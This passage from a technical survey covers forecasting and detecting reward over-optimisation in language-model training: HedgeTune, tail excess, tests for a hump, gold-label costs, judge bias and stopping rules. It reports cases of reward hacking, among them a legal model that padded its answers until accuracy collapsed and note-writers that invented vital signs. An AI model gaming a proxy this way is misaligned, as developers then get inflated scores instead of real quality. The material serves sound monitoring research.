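This need not have the same sign as the covariance. Suppose that the network has one separate parameter, a logit, for each output. The inner product is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(t(y)-\mathbb{E}[t]\big)\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r]\big),$$

which differs from the covariance in squaring the probabilities, so common outputs count for more. In Wahi's example at λ = 6, where the covariance is about zero, this sum is already negative, so a plain gradient step would lower true quality.

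Real networks also share parameters between outputs, so rewarding one output can make similar ones more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this for a model in which each output's logit depends on a list of features. An output that scores below the initial average generally gains no probability, but it can gain some if it shares features with high-scoring outputs. A correlation clearly above or below zero is therefore more informative than the exact point where it crosses zero.

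### Forecasting the peak from reference samples

Exponential reweighting multiplies the probabilities of outputs with the same proxy reward by the same factor, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of outputs with that score. A developer who knows the average quality at each score under the reference policy can therefore calculate average quality at every λ by reweighting the labelled outputs. The same is true of best-of-n, with percentiles in place of scores.

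Suppose that the proxy percentile u is uniform between 0 and 1 and that true quality is $u - u^{19}$. Quality rises almost in a straight line for most of the range, peaks at the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the top. Under the reference policy, Pearson's correlation is about 0.85 and maximal correlation is 1, so both make the proxy look good. Since the mean of $u^k$ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), mean true quality is

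$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+19} = \frac{18n}{(n+1)(n+19)}.$$

| n | Mean true quality | Pearson correlation among the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| 19 | 0.45 | −0.84 |
| 100 | 0.15 | −0.99 |

The peak is at $n = \sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, and the best whole number is n = 4. By n = 19 the whole gain is gone. The initial correlation of 0.85 does not indicate this rise and fall, but the reference samples used to compute it are enough to calculate the entire curve.

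#### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs from the reference policy, with a proxy reward and a gold label for each.
2. Convert each proxy reward to its percentile u.
3. For any candidate n, estimate the slope of the quality curve,
$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$
4. Find the n at which this slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

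The integral in step 3 is the covariance of true quality and log u under best-of-n. For $t = u - u^{19}$, it equals $1/(n+1)^2 - 19/(n+19)^2$, which is positive at n = 4 and negative at n = 5. The developer needs to collect the gold labels only once, because the same labels work for every n. The slope can also be zero at a minimum or at one of several maxima, so the developer should plot the whole forecast curve before relying on the result.

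HedgeTune also tunes soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, with a probability that increases exponentially, at rate λ, with the output's percentile. Khalaf and colleagues state that the peak occurs where the covariance across all selected outputs is zero, but their proof gives the average covariance within each pool of n draws. The proof's version is correct, because changing λ only shifts probability among outputs in the same pool.

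The first test of HedgeTune used a known curve, with true quality proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Best-of-n quality then peaks at $n = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, and HedgeTune found this peak. A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold reward was a reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies were 44-million-parameter models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Over-optimisation was stronger when the proxies had less training data or when a quarter of their training labels were noisy.

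In runs where the gold score peaked, best-of-n reached the peak with a well-chosen n. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ also reached it, then stayed nearly flat as n grew. Some proxies were harmful from the start, so the best choice for them was n = 1. The results support the theory, but every response had a gold score, about ten million in all, so they do not show how accurately HedgeTune would find the peak with a few hundred labels.

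#### Tests on held-out data

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested a similar forecast on data that had played no part in choosing n. For a pool of K labelled responses to a prompt, they calculate the average quality of best-of-n exactly. If n responses come from the pool without replacement, the one ranked j-th from the bottom by proxy reward wins with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{K}{n}.$$

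Weighting the gold labels by these probabilities gives the whole curve up to n = K.

They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they used half of the data to decide whether and where to limit n, and the other half to measure the effect. The signal for a limit was the "tail excess", which is the average quality of the eighth of responses with the highest proxy reward minus the average quality of all responses. A negative tail excess means that the responses with the highest proxy reward were worse than average.

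Only six combinations, all in code generation, had a negative tail excess. In one, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. In three others, it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. Across the six, limiting n raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with best-of-32, and a soft selection rule did equally well.

The tail excess predicted which limits would help on held-out data, with an AUC of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Rank accuracy, the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model orders correctly, scored 0.97, a difference within the margin of error. So an ordinary measure of agreement over all the scores was nearly as good at finding bad proxies in this collection, but it cannot show at which n the damage begins.

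Over-optimisation can occur even when the tail excess is positive. For $t = u - u^{19}$, the top eighth of outputs has an average quality of 0.57, compared with 0.45 overall, yet best-of-8 is already past the peak. The tail excess compares strong selection with no selection, so it detects when quality falls below that of the reference policy but can miss the earlier point where quality starts to fall. The slope used by HedgeTune does not have this problem.

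#### A forecast from four numbers

For answers that are either correct or incorrect, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a shortcut. Assume that the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers are both Gaussian, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, accuracy rises and then falls. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly $n^*$ draws, where

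$$\log n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

This gives the order of magnitude of the turn, not the exact peak, and is very sensitive to the estimated spreads. If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, n* is 7 for $\sigma_w = 1.5$ but about 260 for $\sigma_w = 1.3$. The formula extrapolates from ordinary scores to extreme ones, so it also depends on the scores being Gaussian far into the tail, which a small sample cannot confirm.

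### When the forecast fails

Training can change which outputs earn a given score. Suppose 80% of the reference policy's outputs with scores near 0.9 are correct. During reinforcement learning, the policy might learn a confident phrasing that earns the same score for wrong answers, so that only half of its current outputs at that score are correct. A forecast from reference samples would still use 80%. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it selects only from the reference policy's outputs. After reinforcement learning, a developer can check for the problem by labelling some current outputs and comparing them with reference outputs that have the same scores. If the current outputs are clearly worse, the forecast overestimates quality.

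Having few samples in the upper tail makes estimates imprecise even for best-of-n, because reweighting gives a few labels much more weight than the rest. By a standard approximation, m labels from the reference policy give only about as much precision as $m(2n-1)/n^2$ labels from best-of-n. With 300 labels, that is 131 at n = 4, 31 at n = 19 and 6 at n = 100.

Best-of-n averages can miss a fault confined to the highest scores when n is small. Gui and colleagues prove that if two quality curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n averages differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of quality. For δ = 1%, this limit is about 10% of the range at n = 10 and 63% at n = 100, so two proxies can have similar averages at n = 10 and very different ones at n = 100.

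In one of their simulations, they added noise from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost Gaussian but has a heavier tail. Under this noise, mean quality must eventually return to the reference average, but it was still rising at n = 512. A curve that rises all the way to the size of the pool is therefore no evidence of what happens at larger n.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse because outputs that almost never appear in a reference sample can become common during training. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied a model that drafts clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy judge rewarded documented vital signs, and so overrated notes with invented ones. The researchers gave a language model eight notes labelled by a stronger judge, had it revise the proxy judge's rubric, and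 then trained the note-writing model against the revised rubric. When the eight notes came from the reference model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after it.

They therefore labelled outputs that optimisation might make common. They drew notes from a model already optimised against the original judge, giving rarer notes extra weight. After a revision based on eight of these notes, the share fell to 1.0%. A second experiment used trivia questions and a judge that favoured agreeing with the user. Collecting a label for every relevant answer took about 450 draws with this method and more than 14,000 with the reference model. Both experiments were about repairing the proxy, but the same sampling problem affects a forecast.

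A developer can cover the tail better by labelling extra high-scoring outputs, as in the earlier check of the top 1%. A forecast also needs labels for lower-scoring outputs, so the developer could label 100 outputs from the top 1%, 100 from the next 9% and 100 from the rest, then weight each group by its share of all outputs.

### A decline or a plateau?

A large gap between maximal correlation and Pearson's correlation shows that a relation is not a straight line, but not that it has turned. Maximal correlation measures the strength of a relation regardless of its direction, while Pearson's correlation measures how closely it fits a straight line. Suppose quality equals u, the proxy score's percentile rank as a fraction, until u reaches 0.3, and then stays at 0.3. Selecting higher scores never lowers quality, yet Pearson's correlation is 0.75 and maximal correlation is 1. The gap is smaller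 for the harmful curve $u - u^{19}$, where maximal correlation is also 1 but Pearson's correlation is 0.85.

We can avoid this confusion by comparing two curves that differ only in whether they can decline. The first is the average-quality curve, which explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation ratio. The second is the best-fitting curve that never falls, called an isotonic regression. To compute it, we group the outputs by score. Whenever a group has lower average quality than the one below it, we merge the two and use their joint average, repeating until no declines remain. If the first curve explains more of the variance than the second, quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

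The table applies this to proxies with three equally common scores and good-or-bad gold labels:

| Success rates at low, middle and high scores | Squared Pearson correlation | Squared correlation ratio | Share explained by the best increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

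In the first row, the increasing function must assign the middle and high scores the same success rate, 0.5, and it loses three quarters of the explained variance. In the second row, quality levels off and the increasing function loses none of the explained variance, although Pearson's correlation is still below the correlation ratio. The same comparison distinguishes the two continuous curves above, since the best increasing function explains all the variance of the plateau but only 85% of the variance of $u - u^{19}$.

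The third row has a real but small decline, and the difference is less than 0.01. The fourth row is a valley, and its difference is as large as the hump's, even though true quality at the highest scores is as good as anywhere. A developer should therefore also look at where the fitted curves diverge.

Chance alone can also put the high group below the middle one. If the true rates are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, this happens in about half of all samples. To set a cutoff for the difference, the developer can treat the fitted increasing function as the truth, simulate new labels from it many times, and see how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. Shuffling the gold labels would give the wrong cutoff because it simulates a proxy with no relation to quality.

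#### Two statistics based on MIC

The 2011 paper that introduced MIC proposed several companion statistics, two of which are relevant here. One is MIC minus the squared Pearson correlation, which measures nonlinearity. *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons* reports from simulations that MIC roughly tracks R² whatever the shape of the relation, so subtracting the part that a straight line explains should leave the nonlinear part.

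Like the gap between maximal and Pearson correlation, this difference can be as large for a harmless plateau as for a relation that turns. It is 0.32 for the plateau and 0.28 for $u - u^{19}$. In small samples it also tends to be positive for unrelated variables.

The maximum asymmetry score, from the same paper, is designed to detect relations that change direction. It compares the best normalised mutual information on a grid of one size, say three columns and two rows, with the best on a grid with those numbers swapped. The score is the largest absolute difference across all permitted grid sizes. If quality only rises or only falls, without noise, the swap makes no difference and the score is 0. On the noiseless symmetric hump $t = p(1-p)$, three columns and two rows give the value of 1 found earlier, while two columns and three rows give at most 0.32, so the score is 0.68.

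It correctly gives the plateau a score of 0. But a valley also scores 0.68, as does a hump turned on its side, where the proxy rises and then falls as quality increases. The score can show that a scatter plot is worth inspecting, but not whether quality is falling or recovering as the proxy rises.

### Tests for a hump

Statistical tests on reference samples can help decide whether the highest-scoring outputs are really worse than those just below them. Any such decline exists before optimisation begins. For the curve $u - u^{19}$, the decline begins at the 85th percentile, but the quality of best-of-n starts to fall only at n = 5. A hump in the reference curve therefore indicates that strong selection may do harm, while the covariance under the current policy shows whether the harm has begun.

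The most common approach is to fit a quadratic, $t = a + bx + cx^2$, and conclude that there is a hump if c is significantly negative. This is unreliable because c is also negative for a curve that rises and then levels off, and more data would only make the false result more significant. For the plateau above, the best-fitting parabola peaks at the 66th percentile and then drops from 0.33 to 0.25, while true quality stays at 0.30.

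Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum proposed a stricter version in *With or Without U?* (2010). Their test requires the fitted slope to be significantly positive at the lowest observed score and significantly negative at the highest. This rules out cases where the parabola's peak lies outside the data, or so close to the edge that it might. The test still assumes that a quadratic describes the data well. For the plateau, the fitted slope at the highest score is −0.45, so with enough data the test would wrongly find a hump. That slope is steeper than the −0.38 for the harmful curve $u - u^{19}$.

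A quadratic fit can also miss a decline near the top of the proxy's range. If quality is $u - u^{199}$, expected quality under best-of-n peaks at n = 14 and then declines, but the best-fitting parabola rises over the whole range because most of the data that determine the fit lie far from the decline.

Uri Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) replaces the quadratic with two straight lines, fitted separately on either side of a breakpoint. The test finds a hump only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. To place the breakpoint, Simonsohn fits a flexible curve and finds the nearly flat region around its peak. He then adjusts the breakpoint within that region to give more data to whichever line has the weaker evidence.

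On the plateau, the second line would be flat apart from noise, so the test would rarely find a hump. On $u - u^{19}$, the second line would fall steeply, but only about 15 of every 100 randomly sampled gold labels would lie in the declining part. On $u - u^{199}$, only about 3 in 100 would, which is too few for any test to work well without deliberate sampling of the top scores.

Tests of monotonicity make fewer assumptions about shape. Their null hypothesis is that average quality never falls as the score rises. Adrian Bowman, Chris Jones and Irène Gijbels (1998) test this by smoothing the data just enough to remove every decline from the fitted curve. They reject the hypothesis if this takes much more smoothing than it would for data simulated from an increasing curve.

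Peter Hall and Nancy Heckman (2000) instead fit straight lines over many short stretches of the data and take the most negative slope. They set the cutoff by simulating data with constant average quality, the case in which false declines are most likely. The test therefore suits plateaus, where smoothing methods can work poorly. Like the comparison with an increasing function, it also reacts to valleys, so a developer who cares about strong selection should apply it only to the upper part of the score range.

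You can also apply these tests to a run's checkpoint averages. The checkpoints depend on one another, but once they are fixed, the only remaining randomness is in the sampled outputs and their gold labels. If each checkpoint has a fresh sample of prompts, those errors are independent and the test is valid for that run. If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, it is better to test the changes in quality on individual prompts, which also removes the variation from differences in prompt difficulty.

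## Can these measures warn of over-optimisation in time?

These measures can only partly warn of over-optimisation in time. With enough fresh gold labels, a signed measure can show that further optimisation has started to reduce true quality. General measures such as maximal correlation cannot do this alone because they have no sign. Evidence from real training is also limited. The most direct trial covers a single run, and the best detection results come from a simulator.

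### Forecasting, detecting and confirming

Forecasting means estimating where true quality will peak before optimisation reaches that point. HedgeTune does this for best-of-n, but the same kind of forecast can fail for reinforcement learning. Detection means noticing during the run when true quality starts to fall. The correlation between proxy reward and true quality among the current policy's outputs suits this task because it changes sign near the peak. Confirmation means showing that a later checkpoint is worse than an earlier one. This requires only a comparison of average quality, but some quality has already been lost by then.

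A late alarm can come with little loss of true quality. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy simulation in which the proxy reward is $1 - e^{-\theta}$ and true quality is $1 - e^{-\theta} - c\theta$, where θ grows during training. With c = 0.15, true quality peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. An early-stopping rule based on noisy measurements of true quality stopped at step 9.2 on average. The same rule based on the proxy stopped at step 19.0, when true quality was 0.547, 3% below the peak.

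The proxy-based rule worked because this proxy levels off, but many proxies do not. The rule also doesn't account for c. With c = 0.45, true quality peaks at step 2, and stopping near step 19 would leave it below its starting value.

### The cost in gold labels

Every measure of dependence between proxy reward and true quality needs measurements of both. Proxy rewards alone cannot show when quality starts to fall, because the same rewards could accompany rising or falling quality. The developer therefore needs gold labels or a substitute they trust. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how, when nobody runs a gold-standard human evaluation during training, the reward curves look healthy and the damage stays hidden until a review after deployment.

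For roughly Gaussian data, the number of independent pairs needed to detect a correlation ρ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2.$$

| Correlation, positive or negative | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

The last row matters most for an early warning, because the correlation passes through zero at the peak and so is small just before and after it. The table counts the labels needed for one checkpoint. Averaging within prompts requires more, because one label per prompt goes to setting that prompt's baseline. With four outputs per prompt, 780 independent comparisons take about 1,040 labels.

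Comparing average quality between neighbouring checkpoints can take even more labels. Suppose the correlation is −0.1 and the next stage of training raises the average proxy reward by half a standard deviation. Average quality then falls by about 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting a change that small takes about 6,300 labels at each checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart takes fewer labels, but the developer learns of the decline later.

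Small evaluation sets can also mislead. For an accuracy near 50%, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives 95% margins of error of about 16 percentage points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% in a 500-question evaluation. If two checkpoints each answer a different set of 500 questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is 6.2 points. Giving both the same questions usually narrows it.

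### What an imperfect judge does to the result

A language model can supply thousands of labels cheaply, but its errors affect the measured correlation between the proxy reward and true quality. If the errors are unrelated to both, they weaken the correlation without changing its sign. The measured correlation is then the true one multiplied by the correlation between the model's labels and true quality. If that multiplier is 0.7, a true correlation of 0.1 appears as 0.07, and detecting it takes about 1,600 labels instead of 780.

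Judge errors that rise with the proxy reward are more dangerous because they can reverse the sign of the measured correlation. Suppose the true correlation between proxy reward and quality is −0.3, but the judge overrates outputs by 0.4 standard deviations of quality for each standard deviation of proxy reward, perhaps because both the judge and the proxy give long answers higher scores. The measured correlation is then about +0.1. Collecting more labels from the same judge narrows the confidence interval around this wrong value but doesn't correct it.

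A developer can correct for this by having people relabel a random subset. If X is the proxy reward, T true quality and J the judge's label, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,T) = \mathrm{Cov}(X,J) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,\,T-J).$$

The first term comes from many judge labels, and the second from the smaller set that people have also labelled. If the disagreements T − J have a fifth of the variance of true quality, the human-labelled set can be about a fifth of the size otherwise needed.

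The judge should also not be used in training, so that the policy does not learn to exploit it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in their safety experiments, where a 235-billion-parameter model judged the outputs of much smaller ones. They acknowledge that this judge was not a perfect ground truth.

A developer who changes the evaluation during a run could mistake the resulting difference in scores for over-optimisation. Verma reports two 500-question evaluations of the same checkpoint that gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the cause of the difference remains unresolved.

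### Pooling can reverse the sign

Suppose a developer labels three answers to a hard prompt and three to an easy one:

| Outputs | Proxy rewards | True quality | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | −1 |
| Easy prompt | 6, 7, 8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −1 |
| All six together | | | +0.76 |

For both prompts, the highest-scoring answer is the worst. The pooled correlation is positive only because the easy prompt has higher scores and better answers, and optimisation cannot exploit this difference between prompts. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

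Pooling checkpoints can hide a turn in the same way. Suppose an early checkpoint has proxy rewards of 2, 3 and 4 with quality 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the latest checkpoint has the values in the easy prompt's row. The pooled correlation is +0.88, but the correlation within the latest checkpoint is −1.

### Trends, repeated checks and sudden drops

Ordinary p-values assume independent observations, but neighbouring points on a training curve are rarely independent. If two unrelated curves each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, the standard error of the correlation between the curves over 100 checkpoints is about 0.31, rather than the 0.10 expected for independent points. The usual 5% test then finds a "significant" relation about half the time. The problem is worse for curves with steady trends, because anything that rises throughout a run, including the step count, correlates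 strongly with the proxy reward.

Drawing fresh prompts at each checkpoint makes the labelling errors independent, which avoids part of the problem. Correlating the changes between checkpoints, rather than the values themselves, removes a steady trend but amplifies the noise.

Even a valid test will raise false alarms if the developer runs it often enough. Twenty independent checks at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the twenty checks lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of labels needed to detect a correlation of 0.1 from about 780 to 1,490 per check. Requiring two alarms in a row at the 5% level instead lowers the chance to about 4%, but delays the warning.

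Picking the best checkpoint after many checks causes a related bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest of their scores is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run whose score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The researchers chose step 25 from ten monitored checkpoints and caution that these repeated measurements are not independent confirmation.

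Sudden drops may come without warning. Suppose accuracy at successive checkpoints is 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and then 30%. No statistic computed from the first four values would predict the fifth, but the drop is so large that about 28 labels at each of the last two checkpoints would detect it with 80% power. Frequent small checks therefore suit sudden drops better than the fewer, larger checks that slow declines call for.

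Some drops that look sudden in the averages have a gradual beginning among the top scores. Imagine a worthless type of output with a very high proxy reward, whose odds of appearing grow tenfold between checkpoints, while all other outputs have quality 0.8:

| Checkpoint | Share of worthless outputs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.73 |
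| 5 | 50% | 0.40 |

Proxy rewards are easy to compute, so the developer could score 10,000 outputs at the second checkpoint and label the 20 with the highest scores. About ten of those would be worthless, although average quality has barely changed. This check cannot help if the model has not yet found the exploit, as with the smaller policies in the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues observed.

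### A trial on legal questions

Sahoo and Shenk came closest to a real-world trial of a correlation as a warning, although they calculated it after the run. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions using their proxy reward for citations, jargon and length. The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The rolling correlation stayed near zero.

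Only 11% of the trained model's outputs contained a properly formatted answer, down from 90% before training. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond the 256-token limit on outputs, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the limit may have cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk say a test with a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid answering.

Whether the correlation counts as a warning depends on the alarm rule. The correlation was near zero from the start, so a rule that waits for it to fall from positive to zero would never have raised an alarm. A rule that raises an alarm only if the correlation is clearly negative at the end of the run would not have raised one either. A rule that raises an alarm unless the correlation is clearly positive would have correctly done so immediately, but it would not have shown when accuracy fell. The result is therefore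 a good reason to reject the proxy before training, but it is poor evidence that a rolling correlation can show when accuracy starts to fall.

The gold label also hid much of the damage. Sahoo and Shenk gave a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. Before training, 50% of outputs were right and 40% wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% wrong, for an average of about +0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the average score changed little because guessing had already scored close to the 0 given for a missing answer. If they had scored missing answers as failures, and longer outputs were more likely to lack an answer, the correlation would have tended to be negative.

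The window added noise because it held only 128 outputs (16 prompts with eight outputs each), or about four training steps. Even if all 128 were independent, the correlation's margin of error would be about 0.17, and the power to detect a correlation of 0.1 would be only 20%. The calculation also pooled outputs from different prompts.

Plain accuracy gave a clearer signal. On 84 held-out questions, it fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the 476 steps. The drop from 42 correct answers to 28 is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

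Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "regret gap", the gain in proxy reward minus a scaled gain in true reward. They set the scale using the first 10% of training, assuming that the two rewards moved together in that period. But accuracy had fallen by a third by the end of it, so the assumption failed in this run. The gap ended at 1.10, though it can also widen while quality is still improving.

Yao and colleagues propose another signed statistic, the newly rewarded failure rate. Among the trained model's outputs that earn more proxy reward than the starting model's output for the same input, it is the share that a judge classifies as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all the trained model's outputs, gains in proxy reward are associated with failure. This happened in several of their runs, and they interpret it as evidence that training creates new failures, but the rate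 doesn't measure whether the starting model's output had failed too. They recommend monitoring the rate during training, which would require judge labels at every checkpoint.

No published study appears to have tested maximal correlation as an early warning of over-optimisation. The closest work uses Pearson's correlation. Sahoo and Shenk use it to monitor an optimisation run, and Laidlaw and colleagues use it to define what counts as a proxy.

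### Stopping when held-out scores fall

The simplest alternative to a dependence measure is to track quality itself. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run when its score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. The paper tests this rule in a simulator of a shared computing platform. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, quality peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising, apart from noise.

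| Stopping rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Other runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines in held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Every reinforcement-learning run stops at 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% |

Of the runs that EvalStop ended, 98.3% were over-optimised. EvalStop performed worse as evaluation noise increased. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the score, it caught 89% of over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 7% of the others. At 0.12, it caught 70% and wrongly stopped 14%.

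These results come from synthetic curves, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is a test on real training records. They also assumed that the noise at each evaluation was independent, and they expect correlated noise to cause more false alarms.

The simulator's healthy runs kept improving, which makes successive declines rare. On a plateau, where only noise separates the scores, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. Stopping on a plateau loses no quality, but two successive declines are not proof of over-optimisation.

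The rule's alarms also come late. By default, the simulator evaluated each run at intervals of 15% of its planned length. If quality peaks at 60%, the first two declines appear at 75% and 90%, when the run is nearly over. Evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% at 30%. Stopping after a single decline ended 127 of the 200 simulated runs early, compared with 93 under the default rule, while requiring four declines ended only two runs early.

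The training reward is a poor substitute for held-out scores. In Verma's runs, it trailed the model's real ability by an estimated 50 to 100 steps. In one run, a search agent's reward held at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, so waiting longer would not have helped.

Verma suggests measuring the lag by shifting the reward curve against the held-out curve and choosing the shift with the highest correlation. This method is unreliable when both curves have strong trends, because they correlate highly at almost any shift. It is more reliable when the curves have several distinct rises and falls to line up.

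### Signals that need no gold labels

Researchers have also looked for signs of over-optimisation in the model's behaviour or internal activity. Pan and colleagues set up an anomaly-detection task, Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted, human-checked policy and classifies another policy as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions in the same situations.

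They used 74 policies of various sizes from their traffic and pandemic simulations. The table gives the AUC for two of the detectors, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one:

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
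| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The detector with the best single result did worse than chance on the pandemic task. Every detector scored below 0.60 on at least one task, and a developer would not know in advance which to trust. The samples are small, with only 42 pairs of policies behind the pandemic figures. The policies were trained separately, rather than being successive checkpoints from one run, so the results do not show how early a detector would react during a run.

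KL divergence from the reference policy has a similar weakness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move was good. In the *Autorubric* run, the validation score fell even though KL divergence stayed bounded and the outputs kept their required format. The training score also fell, so this was not strictly over-optimisation, but it shows that a bounded KL divergence does not guarantee stable quality.

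*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that a KL-based stopping rule did worse than a fixed stopping point. Across nine runs in which a small model learned from a larger one, average accuracy was 32.14% with the KL rule and 33.13% when every run stopped at step 40. These runs used distillation, not optimisation of a proxy reward, and the researchers compared the rules on runs they had already observed.

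Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure a quantity inside the policy instead. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer transforms. Their "energy loss" is the sum of the absolute values entering the final layer minus the sum of those leaving it, averaged over the tokens of a response. It rose gradually during reinforcement learning in all the models they tested, and rose more in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking.

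Because energy loss also rises in normal training, a developer would need gold labels from earlier runs to decide how large a rise is harmful. Miao and colleagues use energy loss to penalise the reward, not to decide when to stop training. With Llama3-8B on one dialogue benchmark, GPT-4 preferred the penalised model's responses in 68% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained model's in 12%. That suggests energy loss tracks something harmful, but it doesn't show that energy loss rises before quality falls.

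Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that the internal states of a policy's deeper layers are more similar for two responses with the same human preference label than for two with different labels. They fed these states into the reward model and kept updating it during training. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. When they added the states without updating the reward model, the win rate was 27.4%. The states seem to carry information about quality, but extracting it requires training. The experiments tested whether this method improves the reward model, not whether the states can warn of over-optimisation.

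Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe stress tests that alter an output's formatting or its content and compare how much the proxy's score changes. If the score changes a lot when the formatting is altered, that suggests the score gains are spurious. They warn, however, that any signal used as a penalty or stopping criterion comes under optimisation pressure itself. In a simple version of this, Sahoo and Shenk's score for how lawyerly an answer looked depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. By the end, nearly every output scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

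### A proposed monitoring procedure

The following procedure is a proposal derived from the evidence above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, fix the definition of a gold label, the evaluation settings and the alarm rules. Decide how to score missing answers.
2. Label several reference outputs for each of many prompts, and compute the average within-prompt correlation. If it is not clearly positive, repair the proxy before optimising.
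3. Use these labels to forecast the quality curve. For best-of-n, the forecast can set n. For reinforcement learning, use it only to decide when to check more often.
4. At every checkpoint, measure quality on 50 to 100 prompts to catch sudden drops. Score thousands of outputs with the proxy, and inspect those with the highest rewards.
5. At about five planned checkpoints, label four outputs for each of 260 fresh prompts. Compute the within-prompt Pearson correlation and a general measure such as distance correlation, after subtracting each prompt's average from both variables. To set the cutoff for the general measure, shuffle the labels within prompts.
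6. If a language model supplies the labels, have people relabel a random subset. Check whether the judge's errors rise with the proxy reward.
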